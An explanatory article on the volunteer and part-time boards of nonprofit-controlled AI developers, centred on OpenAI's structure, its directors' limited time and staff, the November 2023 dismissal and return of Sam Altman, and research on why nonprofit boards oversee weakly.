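# Volunteer and unpaid boards of nonprofit-controlled AI developers

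## What does it mean for a nonprofit to control an AI company?

A nonprofit controls a company when it has the legal power to appoint and remove the company's directors, regardless of how much of the company's value it owns. This arrangement predates the AI industry. Hwang and Lund's law review essay *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* lists the brewer Carlsberg, the Guardian newspaper and the watchmaker Rolex among businesses controlled by a foundation, charity or trust. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the main example among large AI developers. It is controlled by OpenAI, Inc., a charity founded in 2015 and renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, referred to here as "the OpenAI nonprofit" under both names. The nonprofit's outside directors, meaning board members whom neither the charity nor the company employs, serve part-time.

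By comparison, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees elect directors of the company and hold no financial stake in it. The trust is a purpose trust, meaning that it serves a stated purpose and has no individual beneficiaries. It is not a charity, though Hwang and Lund loosely call it charitable.

### An organisation without owners

A nonprofit may earn a great deal of money, as many hospitals and universities do, but it may not pay out the surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this rule the non-distribution constraint. OpenAI's founding certificate of December 2015, which the charity attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the California authorities, contains a typical version. Under the certificate, the corporation has no capital stock, and none of its income or assets may go to the private benefit of a director,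 an officer or anyone else. If it closes, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. The rule allows reasonable wages, so a nonprofit can employ people at market rates.

The best-known explanation for putting a business under nonprofit control is Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory of "contract failure", which applies when buyers cannot judge what they are getting. A patient in an emergency, for example, cannot compare hospitals, and has some reason to prefer one whose managers cannot keep what they save on care. Hwang and Lund doubt that the theory explains nonprofit breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the goods. It fits AI safety better, since outsiders can rarely check how carefully a developer tested a model. OpenAI's founders gave a similar reason in the 2017 form, where they described research "unconstrained by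 a need to generate financial return".

The drawback of the constraint is that a nonprofit has no shareholders. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, inspect the books and put forward proposals, and they can vote out a board that neglects their interests. Nobody has that position in a charity. OpenAI's early bylaws made the directors the corporation's only members and gave the members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, so the board chose its own successors. The board could have one to seven directors and had to meet only once a year.

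Legal duties partly fill the gap. Directors owe fiduciary duties of reasonable care and loyalty. *Governance and Related Topics*, from the US tax authority (the IRS), describes loyalty as acting in the charity's interest instead of the director's own or somebody else's. OpenAI's directors owe these duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the charity. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Because humanity as a whole cannot hire a lawyer, the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, represents the beneficiaries under Delaware law, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

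### Why most charity directors work for nothing

Federal tax law lets charities pay their directors a reasonable fee, but most US charities pay none. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Compensating Nonprofit Board Members* attributes this largely to custom and trust, since donors, staff and regulators may think less of a charity that pays its board, and volunteers have less reason to decide out of self-interest. Volunteer directors also have some statutory protection from personal liability, which they may lose by accepting a fee. Robinson Bradshaw's *Compensating Nonprofit Directors* notes that the IRS can levy a 25% excise tax on any excess benefit a charity gives an insider, such as overpayment of a director.

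No federal rule requires charity directors to serve unpaid. The IRS advised charities against paying people for board service in a draft of its guidance, but left that advice out of the version it posted in February 2008, which contains only the general rule that pay must be reasonable. State law can also permit paid boards. In California, no more than 49% of a charity's board may be paid for other services or be related to someone who is, but reasonable fees for serving on the board don't count towards that limit, so a charity there could pay all its directors.

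The arguments for paying directors are that the work takes a lot of time, that a fee may encourage diligence, and that pay opens the board to people who cannot afford to volunteer. These arguments become stronger as the task grows. At least for OpenAI, some of the arguments against paying have also become weaker. A charity that relies on donations has good reason to worry about what donors think of directors' fees, but the OpenAI nonprofit's wealth now comes almost entirely from its stake in a company. A New York Times report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) puts the nonprofit's shares at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with rights to a further $26.8 billion. The nonprofit began that year with about $14 million on hand.

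### Votes and value

A charity can control a company without owning most of it, because a company can separate the right to choose directors from the right to share in profits. Suppose a charity sets up a company with one control share and 1,000 ordinary shares. Whoever holds the control share appoints every director, while the ordinary shareholders are entitled to all the profits. The charity keeps the control share and 260 ordinary shares, and sells the other 740 to investors.

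If the company now pays out $100 million, the charity receives $26 million and the investors $74 million. If a board seat falls vacant, the charity alone fills it. If the company later raises money by issuing another 1,000 ordinary shares, the charity's portion of the profits drops from 26% to 13%, but its power over the board doesn't change. It could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint every director. The investors, who would then hold 87% of the value, have no say over the board but can influence the company in other ways, mainly by declining to invest more.

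OpenAI reached a structure of this kind in stages:

- **December 2015.** The founders incorporate OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a nonprofit with no stock.
- **2019.** The nonprofit creates a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, traces the chain of control: the board governed the nonprofit, the nonprofit wholly owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC, and that company controlled the capped-profit business, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest.
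- **November 2023.** The nonprofit's board removes the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returns to the post. The episode started the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.
- **October 2025.** The business becomes OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC). This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects.

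According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The nonprofit nonetheless appoints OpenAI Group's whole board through a special class of stock, Class N.

The nonprofit's power to remove directors is less exclusive than its power to appoint them. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI staff and legal advocates found that the new company's charter also lets shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and every holder votes, shareholders opposing the nonprofit, which holds 26%, would need about nine in ten of the remaining shares to remove a director. If the nonprofit held 13%, they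 would need a little over three in four. Its economic stake therefore gives its control some protection, even though its right to appoint directors does not depend on that stake.

The nonprofit's stake has grown while its control has weakened. In 2023, Reuters reported that the nonprofit had a stake of about 2%, and it also had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. Yet *Not For Private Gain* describes the nonprofit as having management-level control over the whole business in those years, and calls the present arrangement a significant downgrade because the nonprofit now acts through its choice of directors and a set of approval rights. The nonprofit's board can also give up this control by giving up its Class N stock.

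### The levers, and what it takes to pull them

A controlling board's most basic power is to appoint and remove the company's directors. This power works slowly, because it changes who will make later decisions but does not change the current one. It is also much weaker where the same people sit on both boards, since they would have to remove themselves. According to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the OpenAI nonprofit's eleven directors in the autumn of 2026 did not also sit on the company's board.

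Dismissing the chief executive is quicker and far riskier. Under the 2019 structure the nonprofit's board could do it directly, but a nonprofit that only appoints directors has to work through the company's board. The vote takes minutes, but beforehand the directors need a successor who is ready to start and evidence that will convince the chief executive's supporters. Afterwards they have to stand by the decision if employees threaten to leave or investors threaten to withhold money.

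A board may also have the right to approve or stop particular decisions. California's memorandum requires OpenAI Group to get the nonprofit's written consent before it changes its mission or governance guidelines, sells the company or its main assets, creates new voting shares in most circumstances, or amends its charter in a way that particularly disadvantages the Class N stock. The nonprofit does not have to seek out these decisions, because the company cannot lawfully proceed without its consent. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds, but this is harder because its members must understand the test results and decide before the launch.

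Control depends on information. The legal scholar John Coffee wrote that a board of part-time directors "is blind" except for what managers or independent gatekeepers tell it (quoted in Silk, 2007, *Good Governance Practices for 501(c)(3) Organizations*). On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit has strong rights to information. The chair of its safety committee may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever that board regularly receives. The company must also lend the nonprofit staff, research and models free of charge where it reasonably needs them, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Requests for information can also have a direct effect. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that questions before a final review had sometimes delayed a model (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

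A board needs time, knowledge, staff and bargaining power to use any of these levers. Its members need enough hours for the work, and need to be available at the right moment. They need to understand the technology and know what is going on inside the company. They need staff who work for the board and can check what management tells it. They also need enough bargaining power to maintain a refusal when executives, employees or investors can hurt the company by leaving.

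| Lever | Time | Knowledge | Staff | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove company directors | Searches, then regular review | How sitting directors have acted, and who could do better | Help in finding and vetting candidates | Enough to seat people whom investors would not choose |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Long preparation for a short vote | A well-documented account of the executive's conduct | Independent lawyers and investigators | Enough to withstand resignations and lost funding |
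| Approve or stop decisions | Days of work, often on the company's schedule | Test results, contract terms, likely harms | Analysts who can check the company's case | Willingness to delay revenue |
| Demand information | Steady reading through the year | Enough to notice what is missing | People who can question engineers and read technical records | Some penalty for late or partial answers |

Any board can be tested on these four points, and strength on one can offset only a little weakness on another. Directors with excellent technical knowledge but no staff will see mainly what management chooses to show them. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to make good use of the safety committee's power over a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, the group still found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing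 the company.

### Unpaid, part-time and independent

Critics and defenders of nonprofit boards often conflate three conditions that affect the test differently. An unpaid director receives no fee for serving, though the charity may reimburse expenses. A part-time director spends only part of the working week on the role. An independent director has no job, investment or other tie that could bias their judgement.

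A professor who takes a fee for one day a week on the board is paid, part-time and probably independent, although a professor who relies heavily on the fee has a reason not to annoy whoever can end the appointment. An executive who serves without a fee while their firm sells to the company is unpaid and part-time but has a conflict of interest. A charity could hire a full-time chair with no other ties, who would be paid and independent. Few charities do this, which may be why people readily treat "unpaid" and "part-time" as the same thing.

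Each condition calls for a different remedy. Paying directors a fee may help them spend more time on board work, but neither the fee nor the extra time removes a conflict of interest, provides a staff, or gives directors more bargaining power with investors.

Each also requires different evidence. A US charity's public tax return, Form 990, lists directors with their pay and estimated weekly hours. Independence is harder to establish, partly because boards often judge it for themselves. Under California's memorandum, an independent director of OpenAI Group may not be an employee or a manager, but the company's board decides whether any other relationship could compromise that person's judgement. The definition doesn't cover hours or fees. Pay entries also need careful reading, because a director may receive nothing from the charity but a good deal from a company it controls. OpenAI's returns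 list its outside directors as unpaid in 2023 but show that related companies paid them in 2024.

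## What could OpenAI's unpaid directors see and do before November 2023?

At the start of 2023, the OpenAI nonprofit had nine directors. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other six were outside directors, three of whom had left by June. The main public record of the time and resources the outside directors had is the nonprofit's Form 990 for that year, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

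### Three hours a week

The return lists every outside director as working an average of three hours a week, with no pay from the charity or a related company. The entries for the other directors and officers are quite different.

| Person | Weekly hours for the charity | Weekly hours for related companies | Pay from the charity | Pay from related companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each outside director | 3 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
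| Ilya Sutskever, director | 5 | 35 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Greg Brockman, director | 5 | 35 | $0 | $65,000 |
| Sam Altman, director and chief executive | 5 | 35 | $0 | $64,957 |
| Chris Clark, secretary and treasurer | 10 | 30 | $50,000 | $325,000 |
| Emmett Shear, chief executive for ten days | 40 | 0 | $3,720 | $0 |

At three hours a week each, the three outside directors in place that autumn gave about 468 hours a year between them, less than twelve weeks of one full-time employee's work. They were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. At the same rate, the outside directors' combined time would have fallen from 18 hours a week in January, when there were six of them, to nine by June.

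These figures are rough because the hours on a Form 990 are estimates. OpenAI entered the same number for Reid Hoffman, who left the board on 6 February, as for Bret Taylor, who joined on 29 November during a crisis, so three hours seems more like a standard entry than a record of time worked. Altman signed the return in November 2024, a year after most of the directors who dismissed him had left. But even if the true figure was three times as high, the three outside directors together would have spent less time on OpenAI than one full-time employee.

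The directors also had almost no staff. The charity reported two employees for the year. Clark, its part-time secretary and treasurer, got most of his pay from the companies the board was supposed to oversee. The charity spent $7,685 on legal fees that year. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified on nonprofit governance in 2026, charged $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), so the same amount would have bought about five hours of his time.

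Related companies may have covered some of the board's costs, as they did most officers' pay. The board had advisers in November 2023, and in December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale for a large investigation, so somebody probably paid legal bills that aren't included in the $7,685. The charity itself began the year with about $16.6 million in cash and gave away $2.6 million in grants, so it could have afforded a lawyer and a few analysts who reported only to the outside directors.

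### Why the empty seats stayed empty

Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left first. Shivon Zilis, who now works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left on 25 February 2023, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left on 31 May. The board then had three employees and three outsiders. If each group voted together, neither could elect a new director alone.

Much of what is known about the deadlock comes from *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company's leaders of abandoning the charity's purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed his claims after a jury sided with Altman. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published extracts from the depositions. The board had considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said Altman generally proposed people from commercial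 start-ups, and she agreed under questioning that he had dragged his feet and contributed significantly to the deadlock.

Altman's preference was defensible, because OpenAI had suddenly acquired a mass-market product and directors who had sat on large companies' boards would have known things that Toner and McCauley did not. Sutskever himself later described the board as inexperienced in board matters. But the deadlock kept OpenAI from appointing either kind of director.

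In April 2023 Altman also suggested by email that D'Angelo should step down, because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, used language models from several AI companies. This surprised Toner because, by her account, the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own competing frontier models was disqualifying, and Quora did not train any. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner concluded that the two men were looking for an excuse to get D'Angelo off the board, since he had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022.

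The concern about D'Angelo's conflict of interest had some basis. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI judged directors' independence by whether they held equity in the company, while the law also considers interests in its suppliers and customers. By that wider test, D'Angelo's independence was at least debatable.

Altman also considered donating several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Hurd, whom he still expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate. Toner took the proposal as a sign that Altman did not care about the board's independence.

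The departures halved the outside directors' hours, but they also shrank the board from nine directors to six, which lowered the majority needed to dismiss Altman from five votes to four. Probably nobody intended this, but Sutskever and the three outside directors could now dismiss him by themselves. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

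### What the directors say Altman kept from them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first telling its outside directors. According to trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis, then still a director, testified that the entire board voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She is not a neutral witness, since she has four children with Musk (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*), but her account agrees with Toner's and McCauley's on the basic fact.

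The directors learned by accident who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. The fund invested in young companies, and OpenAI contributed engineering expertise to some of them. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether it had conflicts of interest. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund, Toner testified. This mattered because Altman sat on the board as a director who supposedly had no financial interest in OpenAI.

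On paper, OpenAI's directors and officers had to disclose potential conflicts every year, and the secretary reminded them of the policy, according to the charity's return. Altman told the jury that he never received money from the fund. Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that he said he held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have created a tax problem. That may well be why he held the position, but it doesn't explain why the outside directors had to discover it for themselves.

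Safety approvals were closest to the charity's mission. OpenAI had a safety board that reviewed models before release. In the deposition extracts that Heath published, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal, and three of them concerned this review:

- Altman's assurance that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- His failure to disclose that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without a joint safety board review.
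- His statement that, according to the legal department, a later model called GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review.

McCauley said that directors had seen screenshots supporting the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, also testified that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever, who passed Murati's material to the directors, was a much weaker source because he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

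The remaining incidents on McCauley's list were the ChatGPT launch, the deadlock over new directors, and a false story about McCauley. After Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI, Altman told another director that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley denied having said this.

Any one of these might be an oversight, but McCauley complained about the pattern, because the directors depended on the chief executive for most of what they knew. She told the court that the board's mandate was to oversee the company, and that it could no longer trust the information it received enough to make informed decisions, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

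### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman disputes that reading. Under cross-examination, he said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The board that took over after the dismissal also sided with Altman, though less completely than its public endorsement suggested. Its special committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's report in March 2024 but has never released the full text. According to the summary, the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons and the board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, by then the chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in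 good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

WilmerHale concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony, since half of her six incidents involved safety reviews, but the two accounts can both be right. The directors could have thought GPT-4 Turbo perfectly safe and still objected if Altman misreported what lawyers had said about it. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying, said at the trial that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, assuming that Musk's lawyers proved the facts.

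The summary does not settle whether Altman misled the directors on any particular occasion. Zilis complained at the trial that the public never learned what the investigators had found. McCauley doubted that Taylor could judge Altman impartially, because Altman had earlier proposed Taylor for the board. But Sutskever knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor or of Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary who joined the board with Taylor.

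### The dismissal and the return

By Toner's account, the discussions began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. He then raised them with all three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, based mostly on material from Murati, and sent it to the three using a form of disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

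The memo named several people who could have confirmed or corrected its claims. Sutskever spoke to none of the ones the lawyers asked him about, and he didn't recall the directors discussing doing so. "It didn't occur to me," he said. The directors talked to Murati. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Toner testified that the directors did not hear from Altman or Brockman, pull either man's personnel file or consult Microsoft.

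On 16 November 2023 the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, recounts. They told Altman the next day. He testified that they gave no reason beyond a lack of candour, and that he warned them a blog post would throw the company into chaos. They answered that it was too late to stop it. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president. (Schedule O of the charity's return, which lists dates of service, has both men leaving the board on 19 November. The WilmerHale summary gives the 17th.)

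Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to keep their decision to remove Altman in place. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had said so even more directly. The board also discussed merging with Anthropic and having its chief executive, Dario Amodei, run OpenAI. Toner called this an option worth considering among difficult ones. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

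Murati did not help the directors who had promoted her. She had told the board she did not want to serve as interim chief unless it could "legitimize" the decision to dismiss Altman, and Toner was frustrated that Murati would not tell her staff how much her complaints had contributed to it. Murati's texts with Altman show that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the dismissal. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

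By then Nadella had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. More than 750 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them, with Murati's name first. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board on 29 November, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined.

The old directors won concessions in the settlement. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and he had to wait for the outcome of the WilmerHale review before rejoining the board in March 2024.

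### Were they short of time, or of leverage?

One explanation of the failure is that part-time directors with no staff and unreliable information made a badly prepared decision. WilmerHale's findings fit this explanation well. The firm found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that the directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way", but nearly all of them soon threatened to leave.

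But Sutskever's case also counts against this explanation. Although he worked at OpenAI full-time, saw its executives constantly and had a technical understanding that few people could match, he still relied on second-hand claims, misjudged the employees and changed sides within four days. In his deposition he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The directors also hurried partly on purpose. They feared that Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he heard about their discussions, and each additional interview would have made a leak more likely. A board with plenty of time would still have had to choose between a thorough inquiry and a secret one. An independent lawyer on permanent call might have helped, because the lawyer's questions to staff would have been routine and wouldn't have revealed the directors' discussions.

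The other explanation is that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked the means to resist the people who wanted him back. The charity had about $20 million, whereas employees held equity worth far more, and the dismissal threatened their chance to sell it. According to Heath, while Microsoft was discussing whether to take on the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares.

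Microsoft was in an even stronger position. A filing by Musk's lawyers describes a 2023 agreement that gave Microsoft rights to all the intellectual property, except AGI, that OpenAI had developed or would develop during the agreement's term. Microsoft also supplied the computing power, so if OpenAI's staff had moved there, it would have had the people, the technology and the machines, while the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few employees. Nadella told the court that he wanted to "hang onto the band" one way or the other.

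This explains the reversal better than the lack of time does. Nobody seems to have persuaded the directors that they were wrong about Altman. As late as Sunday they publicly stood by their reasons, and Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit. Sutskever said he changed his mind because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed", and he did not claim that his memo was mistaken.

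The two explanations overlap, however, because the board lost some of the support it might have had by preparing poorly. Murati complained at the trial that the board had not followed a process people could trust and had not been transparent about it. She was the executive best placed to vouch for the decision, but she led the petition against it. If the directors had secured her public backing, lined up a successor and given employees a detailed account of their reasons, fewer people might have signed. It is doubtful that this would have been enough, because the staff would still have had equity to protect and a standing offer from Microsoft.

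### What pay would have changed

If lack of time was the problem, a fee might have helped. If it had persuaded each of the three outside directors to work eight hours a week instead of three, together they would have worked about 1,250 hours a year, enough to interview the people named in the memo, read the safety board's decisions and prepare a successor.

Paying the directors would have done much less to close the other gaps. The seats stayed empty because the board could not agree on any of the four AI safety candidates it was discussing, not because the work was unpaid. Directors with an extra five hours a week would have learned who owned the Startup Fund only if they had used the time to ask questions that the annual disclosures should already have answered. The charity would probably have learned more by spending the same money on its own lawyer or investigator.

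If the problem was leverage, paying directors would not have solved it. No plausible fee for three people would have offset billions of dollars in employee equity or stopped Microsoft from hiring the staff. Fees could even have made things worse if they came from related companies, as they did for OpenAI's outside directors from 2024, because a director who is paid by the company could lose that income in a fight with its chief executive.

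In November 2023 the three outside directors had no pay and no OpenAI shares at stake. Sutskever, whose vested shares were worth about $4 billion, changed sides before they did. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, so his case is weak evidence of how money affects judgement.

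## Why do nonprofit boards often oversee weakly?

Charity directors have no financial reason to put effort into monitoring, which means finding out what management does, judging it and correcting it. Economists treat this as an agency problem, which arises when one person (the agent) makes decisions, another (the principal) bears the consequences, and checking on the agent takes considerable effort. Shareholders have this problem with managers. Charities have it twice, because managers may neglect the charity's purpose and directors may neglect to watch the managers.

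### What owners would otherwise do

Hansmann's theory of contract failure gives a reason to trust a nonprofit's managers, but it does not explain who would notice if they were lazy or mistaken. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes even the reason for trust, arguing that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It also argues that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating, since a manager who gains little from cutting corners may also gain little from taking care.

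The standard account of what boards are for comes from *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), which divides decisions into four steps: proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results and rewarding the people responsible. When the people running an organisation do not bear most of its gains and losses, Fama and Jensen expected it to split these steps, with managers proposing and carrying out decisions and a board ultimately responsible for approving them and measuring the results.

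Charities and large companies both have boards, but a company also has shareholders. They are its "residual claimants", entitled to whatever remains after it has paid wages, debts and other bills. A nonprofit has no residual claimants, so no owner loses money when its board fails to do its job.

The threat of a takeover gives a company's board a reason to fix poor management, but a nonprofit's board faces no such threat. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $10 billion under good managers but sell for $7 billion under the present ones. Outsiders can see the low share price, and a rival could offer the shareholders $8 billion, replace the managers and directors, and gain $2 billion if the full value returned. A charity that achieves 30% less than it could has no share price to reveal the shortfall, and nobody can make money by buying the right to replace its board.

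Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf, whereas a charity's donors and beneficiaries usually cannot. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* blames the failure of nonprofit oversight on these strict rules about who may sue, combined with very high agency costs. It proposes that charities or their founders contract with independent monitors who could enforce the charter and the directors' duties in court. This would give the monitors one of the powers owners have without giving anyone a claim on the profits.

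Fama and Jensen thought that the threat of takeover also affects who can safely sit on a board. A listed company can give influential seats to its own managers, who know the business best, because shareholders can still sell to a rival if those managers protect one another. A charity can't be taken over this way, so they expected its board to include few insiders or none. In mid-2023, OpenAI employees held three of the six seats on the nonprofit's board. This made it closer to a corporate board than to the charity board Fama and Jensen described, even though no takeover could have displaced it.

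Insiders are still important on a board because, according to Fama and Jensen, top managers can tell it about each other's work, and they can do so more safely if nobody can dismiss them without the board's consent. OpenAI's outside directors got their case against Altman in much this way, when Sutskever passed on material that came mostly from Murati. But Murati was not a director, so she had less protection than Fama and Jensen recommend for someone informing on the chief executive.

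### Why directors may not act as monitors

Agency theory assumes that directors understand monitoring to be their job. *The Board as a Monitor of Organizational Activity* (Miller, 2002), a study of twelve nonprofit boards, found that this understanding varied. Individual directors' views of their relationship with the chief executive, and of what monitoring covered, influenced whether and how they monitored. For example, a director who sees the chief executive as a colleague in need of support may regard close questioning as a sign of distrust.

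Miller also found that directors tended to monitor what they knew from their professions instead of measuring progress towards the mission. An accountant can tell whether the accounts are sound, but may not know what counts as good work in the charity's field. Miller linked this habit to ambiguous rules of accountability and unclear measures of performance. Miller's sample of twelve boards is too small to show how common the habit is, but the explanation is plausible, and it could apply even to conscientious directors.

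Directors' limited time also weakens oversight. *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* argues against adding standard "best practices" to a board's work when its directors could use the same hours better. Directors who serve three hours a week can easily spend them all approving minutes, policies and forms. The board may then look diligent on paper while its directors learn very little about management.

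In *Agents Without Principals* (1996), the legal scholar Evelyn Brody questioned whether the lack of owners makes as much difference as the theory suggests. Shareholders in most businesses lost effective control to managers long ago, she argued, so managers make the decisions in businesses and nonprofits alike. Both also depend on outsiders for resources and copy similar organisations, so they have come to behave alike. Hermalin (2002), in *Boards of Trustees in Higher Education*, noted that many criticisms of nonprofit boards echo ones that writers since Adam Smith have made of company boards.

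Brody thought nonprofits had the problem too. Without shareholders demanding profits, a nonprofit can become inefficient or pay for activities that its customers or donors would refuse to fund if they could see them. This waste may exceed the profit that owners would have taken. Her main argument is that a nonprofit board may do worse than an ideal owner who watches everything, but no worse than the board of a company with thousands of inattentive shareholders.

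### What executives and directors report

The largest survey of what nonprofit boards do is Ostrower's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007), written for the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation. In 2005, she surveyed a stratified random sample of US charities and received data from 5,115. Executive directors rated how active their boards were in eight areas. The table, taken from Nonprofit Law Blog's summary of the results, gives the share who chose "very active", the top of a four-point scale.

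| Board's task | Executives who rated the board "very active" |
|---|---|
| Financial oversight | 52% |
| Setting policy | 52% |
| Planning for the future | 44% |
| Monitoring programmes and services | 32% |
| Fundraising | 29% |
| Community relations | 27% |
| Educating the public about the charity | 23% |
| Monitoring the board's own performance | 17% |

With this many answers, chance would move each figure by only a point or two. There is more uncertainty about who answered and how candidly. Charities chose whether to take part, and Nonprofit Law Blog noted Ostrower's warning that voluntary, self-reported answers would make boards look better than they are. Executives are also questionable judges of monitoring because boards are supposed to monitor them, and a chief executive with something to hide might be happy with a passive board.

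The differences between tasks are more reliable than the absolute levels, since the same executives rated every task. Boards were much more active in overseeing money than programmes, as one would expect from Miller's findings. Accounts come in a standard form that many directors can read, but few boards have anything comparable for judging the quality of the charity's work.

For its *2015 Survey on Board of Directors of Nonprofit Organizations*, Stanford Graduate School of Business surveyed 924 directors in autumn 2014 with BoardSource, which supports nonprofit boards, and GuideStar, which provides information about charities. The researchers reported that over a quarter of directors lacked a deep understanding of their organisation's mission and strategy. Nearly a third were dissatisfied with the board's ability to evaluate the organisation's performance. Most did not consider their fellow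 directors very experienced or engaged.

Some of the survey's questions concerned facts, such as whether the board had an audit committee, which directors are less likely to misjudge than their colleagues. *What Can For-Profit and Nonprofit Boards Learn from Each Other?* (Donatiello, Larcker and Tayan, 2015) reported that 42% of the organisations had no audit committee, and that many, especially small ones, tracked their finances through monthly bank statements. About 80% said that they formally evaluated the chief executive, but 39% set no explicit targets for the evaluation, and 36% of boards never evaluated themselves.

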